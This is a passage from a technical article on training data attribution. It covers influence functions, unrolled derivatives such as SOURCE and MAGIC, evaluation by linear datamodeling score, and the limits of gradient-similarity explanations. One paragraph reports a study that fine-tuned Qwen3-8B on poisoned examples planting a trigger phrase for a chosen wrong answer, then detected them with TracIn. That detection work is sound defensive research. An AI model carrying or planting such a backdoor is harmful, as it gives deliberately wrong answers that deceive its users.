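| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| BERT-base | Grammar of sentences | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 |

The surrogates also shared many of the networks' mistakes. For 75% of the test images that ResNet18 or its surrogate got wrong, both chose the same wrong class. Random projection cut the time to compute the kernel for ResNet18 from 389 hours to about 1 hour on one processor, and reduced τ only from 0.78 to 0.74.

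Part of this agreement may come from learning the same labels. Engel and colleagues note that two unrelated classifiers would have a τ of about 0.5 if both were almost always right and gave outputs near 0 for one class and near 1 for the other. When they fitted the surrogates to the networks' outputs instead of the true labels, τ fell to 0.44 for ResNet18 and 0.50 for BERT-base. They suspect that agreement is higher with the true labels because the network and the surrogate then solve the same optimisation problem.

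Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence, because a kernel machine can match a trained network's accuracy without using anything the network learned. Calder fitted a regression on normalised gradient features to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. When the features came from a network with random weights, the regression was about 99% accurate, while the network itself was at 50%. Training eventually brought the network to the same accuracy as the regression.

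The surrogate results also cast doubt on the usual practice of showing users a few top-ranked examples. Engel and colleagues never found a prediction that depended mainly on a handful of training examples, so they think a short list could be misleading unless it comes with the full distribution of scores. TRAK's last step is based on the opposite assumption, that a few examples matter most. The choice of kernel may partly explain the difference, because Engel and colleagues attribute the even spread of scores across examples to their normalisation.

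### Three claims an explanation can make

Suppose someone explains the prediction of 33 metres at speed 3 by saying that the example at speed 2 contributed 21 of those metres. This could mean that, during training, steps on that example raised the output by 21 metres in total. The derivation and a record of the training run are enough to establish this. For real networks trained with finite steps, the exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues supports such claims, and TracIn approximates the contributions.

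The explanation could instead be a claim that a weighted sum of similarities gives the same output as the model. This claim must be tested on new inputs, and it holds only for inputs like those tested. Engel and colleagues trained support vector machines on the tangent kernels of digit classifiers, then altered the images slightly to cause errors. The support vector machines were much more vulnerable to these attacks than the networks. A surrogate that matches a network on ordinary images may therefore fail to predict how the network behaves on manipulated ones.

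The strongest claim is that the model computes its answer by comparing the query with stored examples. Neither the training record nor agreement in output establishes this. The stopping-distance model reaches the weights (2, 3) whether we train it on exact measurements at speeds 1 and 2 or at speeds 1 and 4. The kernel form divides the 33 metres into 12 and 21 in the first case, and into 20 and 13 in the second. Yet the two finished models are identical, and both compute 2 × 3 + 3 × 9 without comparing the query with speed 2 or speed 4.

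Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no guarantee" that their surrogates reason in the same way as the networks. A network could store training examples and compare inputs with them. To show that it does, researchers would have to find internal units that respond to a match with a particular example, then show that disabling those units changes the prediction. Computing gradient similarity scores does not include this test. Researchers can test influence functions and TRAK by retraining, but this checks their predictions about what a model trained on different data would do.

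## Whether the scores predict the effect of changing the training data

People often explain a prediction by saying that the model would have answered differently without a certain training example. Even an exact record of training does not establish this counterfactual claim. In the stopping-distance model, the example at speed 1 contributed 12 of the 33 metres predicted at speed 3, and the example at speed 2 contributed 21. But training without the example at speed 1 raises the prediction to 33.6 metres, and training without the example at speed 2 lowers it only to 30.

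The contributions do not predict these changes because the remaining example makes up for the missing one. Without speed 1, the error at speed 2 takes longer to disappear, so the coefficient of speed 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and its contribution from 21 to 33.6 metres. In this model, removing an example changes only the errors on the others. In a network outside the lazy regime, it also changes the weights, and therefore the gradient features, at every later step, so the similarities change too.

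### A closed form for fixed features

When the features are fixed, we can compute the effect of a removal without retraining. Let M be the inverse of the kernel matrix *K*, and let cᵢ be the coefficient of example i in kernel regression. Refitting without example i changes the prediction at *x* by

f₋ᵢ(*x*) − f(*x*) = −(cᵢ / Mᵢᵢ) × Σⱼ K(*x*, *x*ⱼ) Mⱼᵢ

The ratio cᵢ/Mᵢᵢ is the refitted model's error on the removed example (target minus prediction). The sum is how much the prediction at *x* rises when that example's target rises by 1. For the example at speed 1, the ratio is 1/5 = 0.2 and the sum is 12 × 5 − 42 × 1.5 = −3, so removing it raises the prediction at speed 3 by 0.6 metres, as we found by retraining.

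Minoza and colleagues use leave-one-out formulas with the kernels of finite networks to score training examples without retraining. The formulas hold the kernel fixed, so if training has shaped the kernel, the scores describe the effect of refitting a kernel machine rather than retraining the network.

### Differentiating through training

Outside the lazy regime, we have to follow an example's effect through every later training step. Suppose the one-weight model takes two steps of size 0.1 from *w* = 0, the first on example A (*x* = 1, target 1.5) and the second on example B (*x* = 2, target 4). The weight moves to 0.15 and then to 1.10, and the final output at the query *x* = 3 is 8.75.

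The step on A raised that output by only 0.55. But if we leave that step out, the step on B starts from 0 and ends at 0.8, and the final output is 5.28, 3.47 lower. The step on A had raised B's gradient feature from 2 to 2.6, so the step on B moved the weight further, even though B's error had fallen from 4 to 3.66.

Unrolled differentiation estimates the whole effect. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive it by giving the example an adjustable weight in the loss and applying the chain rule to each step. If training takes n steps, removing example i changes the output at *x* by approximately

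Σₖ ηₖ ∇f(*x*; *w*ₙ)ᵀ Jₙ₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ ∇ℓᵢ(*w*ₖ), with Jₖ = I − ηₖHₖ

The sum runs over the steps that used the example, and Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss at step k. If the loss is an average over a batch, each term is also divided by the batch size. The matrix Jₖ maps a small shift in the weights before step k to the resulting shift after it.

A plain sum of gradient products, as in TracIn, differs from this formula even if it includes every step. It uses the query's gradient feature at the time of each step instead of at the end of training, and it leaves out all the J matrices. An older method, Hydra, in its fast version, uses the final feature but also leaves out the matrices. In the two-step run, these choices give very different answers:

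| Estimate of A's effect | Query's gradient feature | Factor for the later step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradient products | 3.00 | Left out | 0.45 |
| Hydra | 12.90 | Left out | 1.94 |
| Unrolled derivative | 12.90 | 1.786 | 3.46 |
| Actual retraining without A | | | 3.47 |

The factor 1.786 combines two opposite effects. A larger weight reduces the error on B, which by itself would shrink the shift to 0.324 of its size. But it also makes B's gradient feature longer, and this effect is stronger. A fixed feature would not have grown, so most of A's effect on the final output came from changing B's gradient feature.

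### The dispute over influence functions

Influence functions avoid following the training steps by assuming that training reaches the minimum of a strictly convex loss. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of retraining and concluded that the estimates were often "fragile" and "erroneous". They found that the agreement depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian, and the query.

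Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from the initial weights, whereas influence functions describe a change near the trained weights. Second, influence functions in practice include damping, a term that makes the Hessian invertible but in effect penalises movement away from the trained weights. Third, if the original training stopped early, the retrained network may differ partly because it has trained for longer. The last two parts are errors in the linear approximation and in computing the inverse Hessian.

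For most networks, the two kinds of approximation error were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question. They ask how the weights would change if we raised the loss on one example while keeping the predictions on the training set, and the weights themselves, close to what they are now. The name for the solution is the proximal Bregman response function. These are the rank correlations between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss on MNIST, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

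| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each experiment removed only 20 different examples, one at a time, so correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 could arise by chance. The first column is therefore compatible with a modest real relation, but not a strong one.

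*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) found that the predictions of influence functions lose accuracy as training on the altered loss continues, so they apply to a short period of fine-tuning rather than to retraining in general. An influence score can still help to find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't support the claim that a model trained without the example would have behaved differently.

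### Removing groups of examples

Removing one example from a large training set usually changes the model less than a new random seed does. Researchers therefore remove many examples at once by retraining on random subsets of the data. They predict each new model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The average of this correlation over queries is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

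The 2024 work on unrolling used this test for a method called SOURCE, which does not need to store every step. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. If a segment lasts for a time t (steps times step size), SOURCE multiplies the part of an example's gradient that lies in a direction of curvature σ by

(1 − e^(−tσ)) / σ

This is close to t in flat directions, as in a sum of gradient products, and close to 1/σ in steep directions, as in an influence function. Each later segment multiplies the result by e^(−tσ), because further training erases earlier shifts in steep directions but preserves them in flat ones. SOURCE approximates the Hessian without the network's own second derivatives, so it leaves out the effect that dominated the two-step run. It captures changes in gradient features only by using checkpoints from different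 times.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in their main tests. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and retrained 5 to 100 times on each half. SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task when all methods used a single training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when they averaged scores over ten runs.

Influence functions did better than TracIn for networks trained close to convergence, but worse for networks trained for only three epochs on partly wrong labels. SOURCE was best in both cases, and also when the examples came from an earlier stage of training, before the network was trained on a second dataset.

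More accurate computation can also improve influence functions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined the EK-FAC approximation with an iterative method that corrects its errors. The LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings and often 0.6 after averaging over several networks. In one experiment with a convolutional network, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone. Directions of low curvature were essential, and crude approximations suppress them. So influence functions have performed poorly partly because of errors in approximating the Hessian, although the 2022 analysis, which used a different solver, found that these errors had little effect.

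### The exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. Its algorithm works backwards through training, reloading or recomputing the weights and the batch at each step. It includes the optimiser's memory, so it also covers Adam. One backward pass gives the derivative of one query's output with respect to the weight of every training example, and these derivatives can predict the effect of removing any subset of examples.

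The tests of these predictions kept the random seed and data order fixed. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best of the existing methods, which included TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC, reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods were no better than chance.

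The derivative is exact only for very small changes in the weight of an example. Using it to predict the effect of removing an example completely is a linear approximation, and the LDS fell as the share of training examples removed grew from 1% to 20%. The fixed seed also favours MAGIC, because TRAK averages over networks to predict the average behaviour of newly trained models.

MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights don't make the derivative vary wildly. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model's weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out everything the model learned before that point. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) handles many queries by recovering all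 their derivatives together as a single matrix.

### Different questions on the same model

The near-zero agreement that Li and colleagues found between one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings came from a wider experiment on how the question affects the ranking. They used logistic regression on 20,000 images of clothing. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex, so there was a single best solution and they could compute the effects of changing the data accurately. They then varied one part of the question at a time: the behaviour they measured, the change they made to the training example, or the training that followed. They repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's τ between the rankings of training examples:

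| Part changed | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best wrong class | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Change to the example | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change to the example | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training that follows | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
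| Training that follows | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The effect of re-optimisation was calculated with a damped inverse Hessian, not a full refit. The result is still the clearest evidence against treating a one-step score as an estimate of the effect of retraining. On a convex problem with fixed features, a method can predict the next gradient step perfectly and still give almost no information about where training would end up.

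The near-zero values for removal in the convolutional network probably have another cause. Removing an example and giving it more weight should change the output in opposite directions, but they did so for only 5 to 11% of examples. This suggests that further training moved the output in the same direction in both cases. The 2022 analysis of influence functions found this problem in networks whose training stopped early.

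Li and colleagues also compared linear approximations with accurate answers to the same question. For re-optimisation, agreement fell as the change in an example's weight grew. For a single gradient step, agreement fell as the step size grew when they measured the loss, but stayed high when they measured the logit, which is linear in the weights of a logistic regression.

### Tests on language models

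The optimiser affects the scores too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed an example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the change in loss on a validation example. They compared these changes with two unrolled estimates. One was based on plain stochastic gradient descent, as in most earlier methods, and the other on AdamW, the variant of Adam used to train the models.

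| Model and training | Learning rate | Rank correlation, assuming SGD | Rank correlation, following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation of how the weights change. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. One would expect this if the gradient features change, because larger steps, and more of them, move the weights further from the point where the approximation holds.

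*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 or 152 million weights, trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. For the smaller model, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With just 12 retrained models per run, neither value differed significantly from zero.

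The method worked well over short periods of training. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps, and scored only the text used in those steps. They checked the scores against 48 retrained models per checkpoint. The median LDS was at least 0.99 at three checkpoints and at least 0.86 at the fourth. Dot products of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same test.

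On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 over a longer period of 400 steps, although that test also used smaller batches. Together with the results for Gemma-2B, this suggests that exact derivatives can predict the effect of removing data from a fine-tuning run or a short stretch of pretraining. Nobody has shown that they can do this for a full pretraining run.

Simpler scores can succeed when many examples have the same strong effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 poisoned examples that trained it to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The trained model did so 80.9% of the time. They then used TracIn to rank the training examples by their effect on that answer's logit, removed the top tenth and retrained. The rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed the 500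 poisoned examples instead. Few of the poisoned examples scored highly with TRAK or with dot products of gradients at the final weights, and removing the top tenth by either score barely changed the rate.

### Randomness between training runs

Two runs on the same data give different models if their starting weights or batch orders differ. A score that depends only on the data cannot predict that difference. Ilyas and Engstrom express this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

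E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the output after retraining on the changed data, and E is the average over the randomness of training. A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is the variance between runs, which is the same for every method.

The variance between retraining runs on the same data also limits the correlations that researchers can measure. Suppose it is four times the variance that comes from removing different groups of examples. Then even a perfect prediction of the average output would have a correlation of only 0.45 with single retraining runs. Averaging 20 runs for each group would raise the limit to 0.91. This is one reason the tests of SOURCE needed so many retrained networks, and the LDS of every method fell sharply when researchers removed only one example.

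The scores also vary between runs. On a dataset of clothing images, Bae and colleagues found that combining ten networks raised the LDS of TRAK from 0.08 to 0.26. Averaging raised TracIn's LDS only from 0.20 to 0.21.

Fixing the seed and batch order removes the variance, but the question becomes what would have happened in one particular run, and the answer may not apply to any other. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, accurate rankings of individual text blocks for one run had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 with the rankings for runs that used a different seed, batch size or optimiser. A statement such as "this passage helped the model learn to add" could therefore be true of one model but not of another trained on the same text.

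Patterns across kinds of text were more stable. In repeated runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, at 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share. Lee and colleagues then removed whole categories of text and trained the model for eight more epochs, using three seeds for each removal. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same amount of randomly chosen text. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so part of this difference may come from learning the format.

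## What gradient similarity responds to

An explanation by similar examples usually takes the form "the model calls this image a cat because it resembles these training images, which were also cats". A person will accept it only if the training images resemble the query in some relevant way. Examples with similar gradients do not always resemble the query in this way, even when the similarity scores correctly predict the effects of training.

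### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three tests that any such similarity measure should pass:

- **Model randomisation.** Rank the training examples by their similarity to a query, first with the trained network and then with random weights. The two rankings should be nearly unrelated. If they agree, the measure ignores what the model has learned.
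- **Identical class.** The most similar training example must have the label that the model predicts for the query.
- **Identical subclass.** Merge the original classes at random into two new ones and train the model only on those. The most similar example must still come from the query's original class. If cats and ships both belong to class A, for instance, a ship is a poor explanation for why a cat belongs there.

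They compared 14 measures on six datasets of images, text and tables. The gradient measures used loss gradients at the final weights, with the model's own prediction as the query's label. Seven measures passed the randomisation test: all five gradient measures, and the distance and cosine between activations in the last hidden layer. These are some of the average success rates on the other two tests:

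| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Dot product of loss gradients | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function, normalised as a cosine | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
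| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, which did best on both class tests. The dot products did badly because a few training examples had extremely long gradients. If one example has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and another has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1, the dot product is larger for the second by a ratio of 2 to 0.9. As a result, the same few unusual images ranked as most similar to many different queries, whatever their class.

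This is a flaw when the goal is to explain a prediction by showing similar examples, but not necessarily when the goal is to estimate influence. An unusual image with a large gradient may actually change the output more than a typical one. Influence functions can therefore fail the class tests and still correctly predict how a change in the training data would affect the output.

### How labels help a measure pass

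The gradient cosine's score of 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a loss gradient already contains the label. As with the last layer in TracIn, the dot product of two examples' loss gradients splits into two factors for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights:

(h · h′) × (g · g′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In logistic regression, which has a single layer, h is the input *x*, and g is the vector of errors r, meaning the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the labelled class. Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine is then

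cos(r, r′) × cos(*x*, *x*′)

For example, a model that classifies images as cat, dog or ship might give a query the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With the predicted label "cat", the query's errors are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has errors of (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), so its error cosine with the query is 1. A training dog with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has errors of (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), so its error cosine is −0.5. The error cosine can be negative only when two examples have different labels, so it favours training examples from the predicted class, however little they resemble the query.

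The gradient cosine can pass the identical class test even when the model is inaccurate, because the test compares the training label with the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. In the experiments, a logistic regression on CIFAR-10 classified only 35% of images correctly, yet the gradient cosine passed the test on essentially all queries.

The randomisation test has a similar weakness, in that passing it does not show that a model has learned its features. In logistic regression, the gradient features of the class scores are the inputs, which training cannot change. The gradient cosine still passed the test, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 across the six datasets, because random weights produce different errors.

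The subclass test is harder to pass because the labels no longer distinguish a cat from a ship. When Hanawa and colleagues used the error cosine alone, its success rate fell to about chance. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both class tests, puts the chance level at 1/C for C equally common classes, or 10% for CIFAR-10. A measure that always picked examples from the right merged class would succeed about 20% of the time if each merged class contained five original ones.

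On CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine scored 54% with MobileNetV2 and 43% with a smaller convolutional network. Both scores were well above chance, but the cosine of all hidden layers scored higher, at 71% and 50%. The hidden-layer cosine failed the randomisation test mainly because of its results on other datasets. On MNIST, the cosine of raw pixels scored 95%, almost as high as the gradient cosine's 97%.

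Users often see several examples rather than one. When Hanawa and colleagues required all ten most similar images to come from the query's original class, the gradient cosine succeeded for only 6% of queries with MobileNetV2 and 1% with the smaller network.

These tests are a substitute for users' judgment, since Hanawa and colleagues did not show the explanations to people. Their paper argues that people lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make errors, and that an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks like an error. Even if the explanations did raise users' trust, they could still be incorrect. For example, a measure that always returns an example of the predicted class could make a wrong prediction look well supported.

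### Answer format against task

With language models, it is harder to say what counts as the same kind of example. Two questions can require the same knowledge but different forms of answer, and vice versa. In most datasets, however, knowledge and answer format are correlated. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple-choice, so a gradient that responds only to the multiple-choice format would seem to respond to knowledge.

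Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two. They took five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of computer code. They then rewrote the questions of each benchmark in seven answer formats, which they grouped into three classes:

| Class of format | Formats |
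|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a notation for data |

For 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 datasets, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, given the question. They left out the tables that convert words to vectors and back, so that two answers could not look similar merely because they used the same words. A random projection then shortened each gradient to 16,384 numbers.

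To compare two datasets A and B, they averaged the cosine over all 4,096 pairs of examples, one from each. This average is low if the gradients within a dataset vary a lot, so they corrected for that variation:

alignment = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

Here c(A, B) is the average cosine between the datasets, and c(A, A) is the average cosine between different questions in A. For example, if the average is 0.08 between the datasets and 0.2 within each, the alignment is 0.4. The alignment compares the directions that the examples in each dataset have in common, so it can be much higher than the cosine between individual examples.

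Alignment was near 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same answer format, and near zero between versions of the same benchmark whose formats belonged to different classes. Mathematics problems with options A to D thus aligned more closely with science questions in that format than with mathematics problems in true-or-false form. The 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a class of format had an average alignment of −0.001 and a maximum of 0.03, so 0.4 is far above the noise.

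The figures are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. Alignment was also high between formats of the same class, such as A–D and 1–4, so the effect does not require identical answer symbols. Kim and colleagues found the same order at ten checkpoints of a Pythia model and at ten checkpoints of an OLMo model, from 1 billion to 4 trillion words or word pieces of pretraining text. The order also held after each later stage of OLMo's training.

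A likely reason is that the loss covers only the answer. If the answer is a single letter, much of what the examples have in common is that the model must produce an answer letter, and this enters every layer's gradient through the factor g. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. They used loss gradients, so their result does not show how much of the effect comes from the model's errors and how much from its gradient features.

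The alignment measure also averages out whatever is specific to one question. At most 64 of the 4,096 pairs can involve the same question in two formats, so the average provides little information about individual matches. Among multiple-choice questions, the gradient most similar to that of a photosynthesis question could still come from another photosynthesis question. The experiment shows that format affects gradient similarity more than task does when both vary, as they do in the collections used for most searches for similar examples.

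### What LESS selects

The result matters for LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data that Mengzhou Xia and colleagues published in 2024. LESS takes a few examples of a target task, computes the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of every example in a large pool at several checkpoints, and keeps the top 5% of the pool. Xia and colleagues say the gradient signal "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills the target task requires.

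Kim and colleagues analysed the selections that the LESS authors had released for three targets. The pool contained 270,679 examples, none from the target benchmarks. Kim and colleagues labelled the answer formats with a set of rules, which agreed with labels assigned by hand on 27 of 30 examples. For each target, they divided the share of its own format among the selected examples by that format's share of the pool. Multiplying this ratio by the pool share gives the approximate share of the selection:

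| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Ratio | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | Reasoning, then an answer | 3.2% | 2.4 | 8% |
| TydiQA, questions in several languages | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

LESS favoured the target's format in every case, and the pattern was stable across the three released random seeds. But only about 3% of the examples selected for MMLU had a letter as their answer. Response length changed more, with long responses falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection.

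These selections are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because format and content are correlated in the pool. Examples with written-out reasoning are more likely to exercise reasoning skills, so a method that selected only for skills would also favour them. The BBH ratio also depends on the labelling rules, which missed most of the examples in a source made up of written-out reasoning. Counting that entire source as reasoning lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7.

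Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English question-answering benchmarks, chose the format classes themselves, and had just one structured format. They also accept that training on data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores, so LESS may be useful even if it works for a different reason than its paper claims. But the experiment shows that high gradient similarity alone is not enough evidence that two fine-tuning examples require the same skill.

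### Pretraining documents and model responses

Other studies seem to support the semantic reading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) and *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) looked for the pretraining documents that most influence a model's responses. According to Kim and colleagues, these studies found increasingly abstract relations between documents and responses. The second paper's title describes one such relation.

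The two sets of findings can both be true because the studies compared different things. Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples with one another, and the loss covered only a short answer. The influence studies compared pretraining documents with model-generated text. A document's loss covers a long stretch of prose, so the form of a short answer is much less likely to dominate its gradient.

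The similarity measure also differs. Lin (2025) points out in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the inverse Hessian in influence functions suppresses the leading directions of the gradients, which a plain cosine leaves at full strength. A format shared by thousands of examples could well lie in one of those directions. Testing whether this explains the difference in results would require repeating the format experiment with influence functions.

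### A solved task with an unreadable kernel

A model can also get a task completely right while its gradient similarities explain little. Courtois and colleagues examined the normalised tangent kernel of small networks on tasks of increasing difficulty. The first task was to tell points on a circle from points well inside it. The 100 training points with the highest kernel similarity to a query were largely its 100 nearest neighbours on the plane. When a straight line separated the classes, most of the similar points had the query's label. In both cases a person could see roughly why the network answered as it did.

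They then simplified their shape-filling task. Each input was a row of 64 positions, with ones at two of them, the "peaks", and zeros elsewhere. The network had to decide whether position 32 lay between the peaks or on one of them. After training on 1,024 examples, it was right on all 2,016 possible inputs.

The kernel was highest for pairs of inputs that shared exactly one peak. Beyond this, Courtois and colleagues found it "very hard to determine" from the kernel how the network separated the classes. This is because knowing that two inputs share a peak barely helps predict whether they have the same answer. For example, an input with peaks at 10 and 40 has the answer "yes". Of the 124 other inputs that share exactly one peak with it, 63 have the answer "yes" and 61 have the answer "no".

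The similarity between inputs that share a peak may not come from training. For the first-layer weights, the kernel contains the dot product of the two inputs as a factor, which is 1 if they share one peak and 0 if they share none, both before and after training. A list of nearest neighbours can therefore reflect a part of the kernel that comes from the architecture and the input encoding, without showing the part that solves the task.

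A two-dimensional map of the gradient features was more informative, showing three groups: inputs with both peaks to the left of the centre, inputs with both to the right, and inputs with one on each side. These groups correspond to the logic of the task, although Courtois and colleagues had not given the mapping method any labels. They ran the network on all 2,016 possible inputs and confirmed that it had solved the task, a check that would not be feasible for photographs.

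Courtois and colleagues could not compute the kernel for the two-dimensional shape task because it required too much computation. The U-Net's failure on a complicated outline therefore shows a limit of that network but is not evidence about its kernel. With more than two peaks, networks trained by plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set. Training with Adam solved that problem, but they had no version of the theorem for Adam.

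### Eigenvectors of the after kernel

The map of the two-peak task suggests looking for patterns across many inputs instead of reading similarities one pair at a time. An eigenvector of the kernel matrix is such a pattern, since it assigns a number to every input in a sample. Lin tested whether the leading eigenvectors of the after kernel correspond to features that a network is known to use. An eigenvector ψ can also score a new input *x*:

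F(*x*) = Σᵢ ψ(*x*ᵢ) K(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

This is itself a small kernel machine whose coefficients are the entries of the eigenvector. It outputs the strength of a feature, not the network's prediction.

Lin's first test was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network received two numbers from 0 to 28 and had to give the remainder of their sum after division by 29. It had 512 hidden units that squared their inputs, and it trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Earlier research had worked out how such a network solves the problem. It represents the numbers a and b by waves such as cos(2πka/29), where k is a frequency from 1 to 14. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces waves in a + b and a − b, because

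2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The network then combines the waves in a + b so that they reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Each of the 14 frequencies has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in a, and 28 each in b, a + b and a − b.

The eigenvalues of the after kernel fell into two blocks of 56, each large enough for two of these families. Lin measured the overlap between each block and each family on a scale where 28 is a perfect match and random vectors scored about 1.8. The first block had an overlap of 27.54 with the waves in a and 0.13 with those in a + b. For the second block, the corresponding overlaps were 0.27 and 26.53.

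The two blocks have different origins. The first block already matched the waves in a and b before training. As in the two-peak task, the first layer's kernel contains the dot product of the inputs, which is zero unless two pairs have the same first number or the same second number. This pattern doesn't change when we shift all the numbers around the clock, so waves are its natural eigenvectors.

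The second block initially had little overlap with the waves in a + b. The overlap grew during training, fastest at about epoch 75, just as the network began to generalise. Accuracy on unseen pairs then rose from near zero to 100% by about epoch 100, long after the network had fitted its training pairs. The same kernel therefore contained features that the architecture and encoding supplied before training and features that appeared only through training.

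A one-layer transformer gave a similar result, although its solution was different and used only a few frequencies. These depended on the random seed, so they could not be predicted from the architecture alone. In Lin's main run, the network used frequencies 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer and compared its top five eigenvectors with the four relevant waves. The overlap was between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4, compared with about 0.15 for random vectors.

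The match was weaker in some other runs, and the eigenvectors were clearest where the network had fully learned its task. The overlap with the waves in a + b at the output layer was 4.36 out of 8 in a run that reached only 67% accuracy on unseen pairs, and 3.94 out of 4 in one that reached 100%.

### Grammar in a small language model

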